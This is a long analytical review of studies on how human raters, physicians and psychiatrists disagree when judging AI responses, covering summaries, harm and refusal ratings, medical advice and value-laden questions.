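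Low agreement might come from strong personal tastes or from readers who didn't much mind either way. Chung and colleagues tried to predict each person's choices, which could distinguish the two explanations. If two readers agree 57% of the time, then on average at most about 69% of readers choose the more popular option in a pair, so a model that makes the same prediction for every reader can't be right more often than that. Their best personal model, trained on 90 of one reader's choices, predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices. Taken at face value, this shows that readers have lasting tastes of their own.

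But the score is probably too high. The researchers tested each model on only ten choices, and kept whichever of the ten versions saved during training did best on those choices. If ten versions guessed independently at random, the best would get about 74% right on average. Successive versions of one model are much more alike than that, so the real inflation is smaller, but we can't calculate it from the published figures. A simpler method that avoided this selection predicted about 62%, which shared taste alone could explain. *LiteraryTaste* is good evidence that readers disagree, but weaker evidence that the same disagreements would persist over time.

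Readers' descriptions of their own tastes did little to predict their choices. Chung and colleagues used an AI model to look for patterns in the choices and found 13 dimensions, including suspense, dialogue and sensory imagery. Most readers had weak leanings, though one cared far more about dialogue than anyone else. A preference for dialogue seems unlikely to affect how someone judges a refusal.

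Expertise is a more promising link between low-stakes and high-stakes disagreement. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared readers' judgments of short stories written by people and AI models across five datasets. It found that one group of readers, mostly non-experts, valued readability, while another, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes. Doctors and patients could differ over medical answers for similar reasons.

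### Which causes could matter when the stakes are high?

Unclear requests are the cause of disagreement most likely to recur in high-stakes tasks. If a user asks how much of a painkiller is too much, one rater may picture a parent checking a label and another may picture someone who wants to die. They would disagree about the answer for the same reason that raters disagreed about the PostgreSQL server. This mainly supports the item claim, because a detector that recognises vague requests might work in both settings. It supports the person claim less, because how someone reads a database request reveals little about whom they imagine asking about painkillers.

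Differences in how much hedging raters tolerate could support the person claim. A rater who is impatient with "it depends" in an answer about necklaces may also mark down a medical answer that lists exceptions and recommends seeing a doctor. Preferences about complexity could carry over too, if some people always want the technical explanation, but both ideas are still guesses.

A rater's preference for bullet points or a particular kind of verse is unlikely to matter in the same way. It could decide between two equally safe answers, but the team has little need to predict that choice. A rater who notices that an answer contains a dangerous dose is very unlikely to choose it for its layout.

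The team's own data is poorly suited to finding the causes of disagreement that might carry over to high-stakes tasks. Every item in the OpenAI set has the same clear instruction, to summarise a post, and the summaries are under 48 tokens (roughly 35 words), which leaves almost no room for unclear requests, refusals or long caveats. The team might still be able to use the ratings to identify people who accept a small invented detail in exchange for fuller coverage, and could then check whether those people also accept one in an answer about a drug.

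## How do people disagree about harm and refusals?

When raters decide whether an answer is safe, some are stricter and flag far more answers than others. The team's summary comparisons can't show this difference in strictness. Two raters who flag equally often may still flag different answers. The team needs to know how much each kind of difference contributes to disagreement.

### How much strictness varies in DICES

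DICES is well suited to measuring strictness because its raters all judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. Just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. Counting verdicts this way probably exaggerates differences in strictness, because someone who readily says "yes" has many questions on which to flag a conversation.

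In *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on these verdicts with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.19 among men and 0.16 among women. An alpha of about 0.17 across all raters means two raters gave the same verdict on roughly 57% of conversations, compared with about 48% by chance.

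Comparing alpha with a second figure gives a rough estimate of how much raters differ in strictness. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) correlated each rater's verdicts with the share of all raters who flagged each conversation. This correlation depends mostly on which conversations a rater flags, whereas alpha also falls when some raters flag more than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.51, which put it at the 52nd percentile of the human raters, so a typical person scored about 0.5.

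If everyone were equally strict, alpha would be about the square of that correlation, or 0.26. The actual alpha is about a third lower, which suggests that differences in strictness account for up to a third of the variance in verdicts. This estimate is crude, because correlations are harder to interpret for yes-or-no verdicts and the two papers used slightly different sets of raters and safety questions. But even if the true share is only a fifth, raters' flagging rates would have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 7 for the HealthBench physicians. A rater one standard deviation below the average would flag 12% of conversations, and a rater one standard deviation above it would flag 54%.

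Differences in how strict raters are explain only about 40% of the disagreement between them in DICES, even at the upper estimate. The rest depends on the particular conversation or on how the rater happened to judge it that day.

### Groups and the people in them

Prabhakaran and colleagues also looked for demographic groups whose members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To see what chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. When they combined race with gender and corrected for the number of tests, only White men stood out on their main index, agreeing with each other 1.26 times as much as with everyone else. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with just under twice as often for all raters. The study included only nine White men, so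 a few unusual people could have produced much of this result.

Movva and colleagues correlated each rater's verdicts with GPT-4's and found that these correlations varied about as much among raters of the same race and gender as among raters overall. The standard deviation was 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten race and gender groups. With 350 conversations per rater, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so most of this variation is real. It may not all come from values, though, because a careless rater would also have a low correlation.

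Group patterns can also change with the material. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), 630 people rated the harm in about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 to 4. Women gave higher ratings than men on average (1.08 against 0.85), and Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters (1.20 against 0.77). These results don't contradict the text study, which tested whether members of each group agreed with one another rather than how harshly they judged.

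Experts' strictness relative to the public also differed between text and images. In the text version of DICES, experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters called them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. With images, Rastogi and colleagues found that experts judged 25% safe when the wider pool judged them unsafe, often because experts had missed stereotypes. The image raters used a five-point scale, so the line between safe and unsafe wasn't the same in both studies. Even so, a team that knew experts were stricter about text could easily assume, wrongly, that they would also be stricter about images.

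### Where disagreement about harmful requests peaks

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for requests that divide people. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful. In one set, the mildest version asks how to buy a gun legally, a middle version asks whether private sales are really untraceable, and the worst asks for a guide to smuggling guns. The researchers chose 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range, and asked 100 Americans to rate the harm in each from 0 to 100, assuming that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer.

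People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. This is partly due to the rating scale. If a prompt has an average rating of 92, few people can be far from the average, but a prompt with an average of 50 could have half its ratings at 0 and half at 100. The pattern still matters to the team because it means that greater potential harm doesn't always bring more disagreement. Nearly everyone recognises a request for help with a car bomb as dangerous, but people disagree much more about a question asking which objects academic papers mention most often in cases of self-harm.

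Li and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information explained the ratings.

| Information in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt, such as harm to children | 27.3% |
| Traits and prompt features together | 30.7% |
| Prompt features taken from inside a language model | 39.1% |

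People can differ a great deal even when traits explain only 2.3% of the variance, because traits capture only a small part of how people differ. A trait such as education has one value per person, so a model that uses only traits makes the same adjustment to a person's rating of every prompt. It can explain why someone is strict in general, but not why they worry more than others about guns and less about drugs. It also misses any strictness that the measured traits don't predict. For example, suppose strictness accounts for 15% of the variance in ratings, and traits predict 15% of the differences in strictness. Traits would then explain only about 2.3% of the total variance (0.15 × 0.15). Li and colleagues make the related point that most of the variation comes from the prompts, which leaves little for traits to explain.

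Traits explain 6.9% of the variance in these ratings. They can't explain more variance than strictness contributes, so strictness must account for at least 6.9%.

The evidence that particular traits predict harm ratings is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But their trait models had no term for the individual rater, so one person's 150 ratings counted as 150 separate pieces of evidence about her education. The study had only 100 raters, and the models used 24 predictors. Even 24 random traits would account for about a quarter of the differences in strictness among that many people.

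Better evidence of individual differences comes from predicting each person's ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, nearly a quarter less than the 25.4 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead.

Some of that improvement could come from learning how strict a person is, or that she uses only 0 and 100. But when the model was given only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it predicted better if those ratings were for prompts similar to the new one. Similar prompts gave no consistent advantage when the model was given average ratings. This suggests that people also have particular concerns, so that a person's rating of one question about guns helps predict her rating of another, beyond what her general strictness would predict. All the ratings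 came from a single session of about an hour, so they don't show whether these differences last.

### The same people judging helpfulness and harm

DICES and a set of summary ratings would differ in raters, material and question, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the question. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the raters and material the same. They took prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had a pool of over 70 crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a related project, reports the same comparison and adds a version in which workers gave one overall preference.

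| Question | Agreement in BeaverTails | Agreement in *Safe RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 69.0% |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| Which answer is better overall? | – | 61.7% |
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | – |

Workers agreed almost as often about harm as about helpfulness, which gives the task-rate claim some support. But they judged helpfulness separately from harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine counted as both very helpful and very harmful. This differs from the everyday quality that people judge when they compare summaries. The percentages also don't show whether the same workers dissented on both questions.

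The type of answer made a much bigger difference. If ties were rare, the harmlessness rankings had a kappa of about 0.22, compared with about 0.63 for the safe-or-unsafe labels. Workers probably agreed less on the rankings because they sometimes had to choose between two polite refusals or two equally dangerous answers. Ji and colleagues also showed workers the safety labels first and required them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. When workers saw the same labels, this rule settled any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, so agreement on the remaining pairs must have been below the overall rate of 60.9%.

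The lower agreement on overall preferences in *Safe RLHF* suggests that people also disagree about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, even when they agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Summaries rarely require this trade-off, so we would learn little from summary ratings about how people make it. Agreement may also have been lower because the overall question was vaguer.

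A later dataset appears to show much more agreement. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, also collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 28 full-time workers. Agreement between workers, inspectors, researchers and GPT-4 ranged from 82% to 88%, but these figures don't separate the two judgments. They also don't measure how often people agree when they judge independently, because GPT-4 gave the workers suggested labels with explanations before they decided. GPT-4 also inspected samples of their work, and the researchers sent back batches in which too few labels passed. The guidelines classed questions that came down to personal preference as unmarkable.

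### Misapplied rules, unclear rules and different values

Two people can flag different answers because one misunderstood the task, the rules are vague, or they disagree about what is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for these causes without asking raters to explain themselves. The method marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject, then finds combinations of concepts that predict when each rater will say "unsafe". Comparing a rater's combinations with those learned from experts' labels shows where she departs from the experts.

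Oesterling and colleagues tested the method mainly on AI models. For example, they told GPT-4o to label answers as someone who considers weapons safe, then as someone who considers drugs safe, and the method correctly identified the difference. The paper's main disagreement figure also comes from models. Pairs of AI annotators disagreed on 10 to 20% of the BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. The researchers expect people to disagree more, but these figures don't show how much more.

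The researchers applied the method to the human ratings in DICES and found that some raters had misunderstood the task. These raters flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They would look strict in DICES, but this kind of strictness would disappear when they judged summaries, where no user is trying to provoke the model. Better instructions might also remove it. Some of the variation in strictness estimated earlier may therefore be confusion about the task, although the researchers included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded.

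Disagreement caused by unclear rules is hard to distinguish from disagreement caused by different values. Some raters flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, because the instructions didn't cover whether changing the subject was good enough. But they treat a similar case as a difference in values between age groups. A user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two explanations is blurry. Clarifying the rule and asking the same raters again could help separate them, since anyone who still disagreed would probably have a different view of what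 is harmful.

### Refusing, and how to refuse

Harm ratings don't directly show when people want a model to refuse. Someone might rate a request 80 out of 100 for harm and still believe adults should be free to get an answer. There is less evidence about refusals themselves, and much of it concerns how a model should refuse rather than whether it should. Most of the refusal disputes in MultiPref are of this kind.

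Guidelines can settle such disputes before raters disagree. Ji, Hong and colleagues told their workers that a safe response to a dangerous request counts as safe, so a short refusal does too. In their example, someone asks how to hurt people with sulphuric acid, and a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice beats "Sorry, I can't help you" on helpfulness. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers images as well as text, raters instead give a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness and save scores of 2 or 3 for detailed explanations. Raters who agree about bare refusals under either set of guidelines may only be following instructions.

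The DICES raters who objected when the chatbot changed the subject wanted it to refuse more clearly or correct the user. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, because this could encourage the user to continue. Someone who accepts these replies doesn't necessarily want the chatbot to help with anything dangerous.

People seem more divided over whether a chatbot should give ordinary advice at all. Movva and colleagues examined 27 DICES conversations that GPT-4 labeled safe but most raters labeled unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking reply, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. Raters may have thought that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, or their guidelines may have discouraged it. But raters didn't always agree with each other. Oesterling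 and colleagues found that when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, most college-educated raters called the reply unsafe, while most raters with no more than a high-school education called it safe.

### Strictness or particular cases?

Raters differ in strictness when they judge harm, but they may differ as much when little is at stake. Differences in strictness accounted for 29.1% of the variance when three people scored emojis, perhaps a fifth to a third in DICES, and 2.4% among the HealthBench physicians. The physicians had the most serious task but also a written criterion for every judgment, while the emoji raters had little guidance. The studies differ too much for a firm conclusion, but clear criteria may reduce differences in strictness more than high stakes increase them.

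People still disagree about harm when they compare two answers, where a rater's overall strictness can't affect the choice. The BeaverTails workers agreed only 61% of the time about which of two answers was less harmful, compared with 72% for OpenAI's summary comparisons. Judgments of harm therefore resemble judgments of style in that much of the disagreement is about particular answers. Some of it probably comes from the same person judging differently on different occasions, though neither DICES nor BeaverTails can show how much.

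However, people disagree about style because of features such as length and formatting, and about harm because of features such as changing the subject, asking follow-up questions and giving advice that a professional might normally give. The team's Reddit summaries contain almost none of the features that divide people on harm, so ratings of everyday advice would probably be more useful for predicting disagreement about refusals. To find out whether strictness carries over, the team would also have to collect a different kind of summary rating, such as a yes-or-no verdict on whether each summary is accurate enough to use.

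## How do experts disagree about medical and mental-health advice?

The physicians who graded chatbot responses for HealthBench often disagreed, even though doctors share training and a body of evidence, and these graders were about equally lenient. The dataset has 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, a response and a written criterion. The physicians split on whether the response met the criterion in 22.5% of cases.

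### What predicts a split?

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to physicians' leniency and 15.8% to differences between the 34 criteria, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. The criteria affect verdicts mostly because some are easier to meet than others. They explain only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree.

The researchers then tried to predict which cases would split the experts. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random split case above a random unanimous one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

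| What they tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty of the question | Small differences (20.8% in family medicine, 25.0% in ophthalmology), none reliable between any two specialties |
| Whether physicians graded within their own specialty | No detectable effect, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty |
| Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians | Disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points |
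| Word counts, response length and similar features | AUC of 0.58 |
| Text embeddings, which turn a whole case into a list of numbers | AUC of 0.485 |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that about 97% of the variance in disagreement remains unexplained, but nobody could explain all of it, because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Two physicians picked at random will agree half the time even about a response that divides the profession evenly. With an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%, someone who knew exactly how divided physicians were on every case could explain at most about 35% of the variance in disagreement, with an AUC of about 0.85.

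The embeddings still did far worse than that, which is discouraging for the item claim because a detector that fails when trained and tested on the same medical dataset is unlikely to succeed after training on summaries. Detection may be easier in more standardised tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study that predicted experts' disagreement about eye scans with an AUC of 0.78.

### How much of the residual is individual judgment?

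Besides individual judgment and occasion noise, the residual includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised. Physicians decided that responses met the criterion 77% of the time. If each had passed responses at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, so roughly 36% of the variance in verdicts is shared. The criteria account for about 16 points of this, and the other 20 or so come from the cases and are part of the residual. This leaves about 60% of the variance for individual judgment and occasion noise together, in line with the earlier estimate of 58%.

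The physicians agreed with each other more often than OpenAI's summary labellers did (about 78% against 72%), but their kappa was slightly lower (0.36 against 0.44).

Some of the individual judgment seems to be consistent. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how strict each physician was about particular criteria, it accounted for more than half of the variance they had attributed to the criteria. This suggests that about 8% of all variance comes from such preferences, more than three times the share from general leniency. These preferences would produce roughly 3 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement. A physician who is unusually strict about overconfidence might also mark down an overconfident summary, but nobody has tested this.

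Occasion noise could be large too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest occasion noise might make up 20 to 40% of the residual in HealthBench.

The disagreement rate also depends on which chatbot wrote the responses. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians faced the same 82,500 decisions about responses from 11 models. The benchmark scores agreement from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to criteria that responses met and those they missed. Agreement was below 0.6 in 5.3 to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A disagreement rate measured on one model's medical advice could therefore be far off for another's.

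### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Missing information was one of the few things that clearly made a split more likely. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no important uncertainty, compared with 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously (odds ratio 2.55). They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as with no important uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25).

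Borgohain and Mariathas infer that real medical ambiguity isn't the main cause of disagreement. That may be true only for the kind of question the physicians answered. The 8,526 tagged cases have an average split rate of 19.2%, the same as HealthBench's group of cases about hedging, so they are probably the same cases. If so, the physicians were judging whether a response expressed the right amount of doubt. Two doctors who would prescribe different drugs can easily agree that a response should describe the evidence as mixed.

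Unclear requests also divide raters of everyday answers, so the result for missing information strengthens the case that they cause disagreement in both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. But the tags explain only about 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. It may also take medical knowledge to see that something is missing. A detector trained on obviously vague requests, such as "act as a database", may fail to flag a question about ibuprofen that leaves out the user's kidney disease.

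### Case specificity

Research on medical education has found that doctors' performance varies greatly from case to case. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and his colleagues watched doctors and students examine actors playing patients, hoping to find a general reasoning skill that schools could teach. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) recounts that success in diagnosing one case didn't predict success with another, even within a specialty. Medical educators call this case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency in performance even between problems with the same diagnosis.

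In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, each with one or more questions. Differences between students were the smallest source of variance. About 80% of the error variance came from students performing inconsistently on different questions about the same patient case.

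Borgohain and Mariathas call the 80% "strikingly consistent" with their own 81.8%, but Norman and colleagues' 80% is a share of the error in students' scores, while the HealthBench 81.8% is a share of all variance in verdicts on a chatbot's work. The 2.4% for physicians is a better comparison. In the HealthBench model, it is also the correlation between one physician's verdicts on two unrelated cases, so knowing one verdict barely helps predict the other. The students' exam reliability of 0.54 to 0.58 implies a similarly tiny correlation between their scores on two cases, perhaps 0.04.

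Even weak tendencies become measurable when averaged over many cases, as the HealthBench physicians' leniency did. Case specificity makes it hard to predict one verdict from another, but averages may still correlate.

The inconsistency between cases could also partly come from noisy measurement, as Kreiter and Bergus (2007) suggest in *Case Specificity*. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) partly check this by having 18 anaesthetists each manage two simulated emergencies, such as a hidden haemorrhage during surgery. Two trained raters scored each performance, and their scores correlated at 0.69 for behaviour, such as communication and teamwork, and 0.57 for technical skill. An anaesthetist's scores in the two emergencies correlated at only 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for technical skill. Correcting for the raters'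 disagreement raises these correlations only to 0.26 and 0.30, so noisy scoring explains little of the inconsistency. The anaesthetists' own lapses might explain more. With only 18 people, the true correlations could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.6.

*Multiple tutorial-based assessments* uses a larger dataset that separates inconsistency between cases from leftover error. Differences between medical students made up 8 to 10% of the variance in their marks, while variation in each student's performance from one course unit to another made up 28 to 36%. However, Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007) found in *Clinical competence* that students' exam performance depended on a general problem-solving ability as well as on specific knowledge.

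All these studies measure how well people practise medicine, which may vary more between cases than how they judge someone else's advice. A physician can dislike overconfident answers without knowing much about the disease. But if a physician's verdict on advice about a rash is such a poor predictor of their verdict on advice about a headache, the team should expect their opinion of a Reddit summary to predict either verdict even less well.

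### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

The HealthBench criteria left physicians relatively little room to apply their own standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists much more room. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user with a drinking problem says only that his after-work routine has become more "elaborate". Four AI models answered each message. After a 90-minute session to discuss the scales, the psychiatrists rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

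The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight scales. The reliability of one psychiatrist's rating was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest, at 0.087, for boundaries, which covered how clearly an answer explained the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Reliability was 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood.

Jafari and colleagues didn't report reliability for each type of problem. They reported how far the psychiatrists' ratings were, on average, from their mean.

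| What a bad answer might do | Average deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Collude with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
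| Punish behaviour linked to ADHD | 0.461 |

According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category, but in the table hallucinations divided them slightly more. The same people used the same scales throughout, so the table is better evidence that disagreement rises with the stakes than a comparison between datasets would be. But the effect is small. Disagreement on suicide and ADHD differs by 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26), and the two categories differ in topic as well as risk. When the researchers grouped the messages by severity instead, the most serious produced the most disagreement (0.552), but the mildest produced slightly more than the moderate ones (0.512 against 0.497).

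In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C thought an answer suited to one culture could be wrong for another. Psychiatrist C also gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas Psychiatrist A accepted an answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

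This difference explains most of the disagreement over boundaries, where psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues note that a negative value means agreement worse than chance, and infer that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But constant differences in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they never rank two answers in opposite orders. In a pairwise comparison, psychiatrist C's rule would rarely distinguish between the two answers, because so few answers met it.

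The harm ratings are even more relevant to the person claim. The paper interprets psychiatrist C's high scores on severity and likelihood (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw more danger than the others. But on the published scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm or no chance of it, so C seems to have considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did. C also gave the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. If the same person can be the most lenient about harm and the strictest about boundaries on the same answers, strictness about summaries may be a poor predictor of strictness about safety.

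Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreements reflect clinical philosophies that further discussion can't reconcile. The interviews make this plausible, but only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from that of the individual psychiatrist. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so the study can't measure how consistently each would rate the same answer again. Some of the dispute over boundaries may come from the wording of the scale, which requires a "clear role statement" at level 4 but doesn't specify how to rate an answer that recommends a professional without that statement.

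Clinicians may agree more when they give a single verdict. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. This range includes the 72% for summaries, but the match is weak evidence for the task-rate claim because OpenAI used challenging conversations and we can't correct for chance agreement without knowing how many answers the clinicians called desirable.

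### Do laypeople and experts disagree about the same answers?

Few of the people who compare summaries are doctors, so using their ratings to predict physicians' disagreements changes the raters as well as the task. The person claim therefore doesn't apply. The item claim could help, but only if the answers that divide laypeople also divide physicians.

Several studies compare the average opinions of experts and laypeople. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from a Reddit forum for medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople scored how trustworthy, actionable and easy to understand each answer was.

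The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most complete (4.19 out of 5) and Gemini's the least (2.98). The laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand (4.20) and ChatGPT's the hardest (3.83). The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to follow when the physicians rated them more complete (r = −0.38). But the laypeople rated ChatGPT's advice the most actionable and Gemini's the least, which matches the physicians' ranking on completeness.

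The study can't show how well laypeople's trust tracks medical accuracy. Trust and physician-rated accuracy correlated at 0.47 for Gemini's answers, 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's, but each correlation was based on only 30 answers. The physicians' and laypeople's average ratings each had a reliability of about 0.5, so even if trust tracked accuracy perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.5. The physicians weren't much more consistent with one another than the laypeople were. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician's rating and about 0.09 for one layperson's.

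Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI and clinicians' replies to 59 patient messages. They report that laypeople's satisfaction didn't necessarily match clinicians' ratings. Laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology replies, while clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest for quality and empathy. But laypeople's average satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error. There is clearer evidence that laypeople preferred longer replies from clinicians, whose replies averaged 254 characters. Length made no clear difference to their satisfaction with the AI's replies, which averaged 1,471 characters, so the preference may disappear once an answer is long enough.

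Experts care about style too. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts reviewed AI-generated health counselling, and about a quarter of their 79 remarks concerned tone or language, including complaints that the advice was condescending or too direct. Experts and laypeople can also have similar tastes. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients, clinicians and third parties mostly rated AI answers as at least as empathetic as physicians' answers. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that answers rated as more empathetic sometimes had more potential for harm and departed further from the scientific consensus.

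All these comparisons use average ratings, which don't show whether the same answers divide both groups. Laypeople might disagree about whether an answer is too technical, while physicians disagree about whether it should have included a question about the patient's other drugs. Everyone in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated every answer, so researchers could use the data for a rough first test, checking whether the answers with the most varied trust ratings from laypeople also had the most varied accuracy ratings from physicians. A better test would include more physicians and have both groups answer the same question, such as whether the advice is safe to follow.

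## How do people disagree about political and value-laden answers?

People who disagree about whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion want different things from the answer, so they usually can't find out who is right, as two physicians who disagree about a drug often can. The team's summary ratings could still help predict such disputes if people divide over political answers along the same lines as they do in everyday ratings.

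### Agreeing with the rules, or with each other

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to up to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. To compare the public's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the researchers gave the rules to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers.

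People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the Spec's sections on honesty and humility, fairness, and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

These results measure how often people agree with a model that applies the Spec, not how often they agree with each other. A gap on sexual content could mean that the public is split, or that nearly everyone wants something the Spec rules out.

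If the 80% counts individual choices between two answers, it limits how much people can disagree with each other. If 80% of people side with the model on every pair of answers, two people picked at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. If everyone sides with the model on the same 80% of pairs and against it on the rest, people always agree with each other. Other patterns fall in between, so the result is compatible with both the 72% for summaries and near-total consensus. OpenAI left disagreement among the participants for future research.

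### How serious do raters think a question is?

The company released the individual judgments as CoVal. A model wrote the answers from different points of view so that participants had real alternatives (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants first flagged any answer they found unacceptable, which they did in about 27% of assessments. They then ranked the answers by personal preference and by what is best for the world, and gave the importance rating.

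CoVal is unusual in including an importance rating, which records how high each rater thinks the stakes are. Researchers who compare summaries with medical advice usually have to judge the stakes themselves. CoVal's two rankings also let researchers check whether people disagree less when they think about others.

No published analysis appears to examine whether disagreement in CoVal rises with importance or changes between the two rankings. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses both rankings, but turns them into simulated elections to study collective consent.

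The prompt about whether people should stop eating beef shows how the analysis could work. Answer A lists the considerations and leaves the decision to the reader, B defends eating beef as a personal right, C as part of people's heritage, and D tells people to stop. Of the 14 participants who judged the prompt, 13 personally preferred A to D, but the group was much more divided between A and B.

| Ranking | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | Pairs of people on opposite sides |
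|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 7 | 6 | 1 | 42 of 91 (46%) |
| Best for the world | 8 | 3 | 3 | 24 of 91 (26%) |

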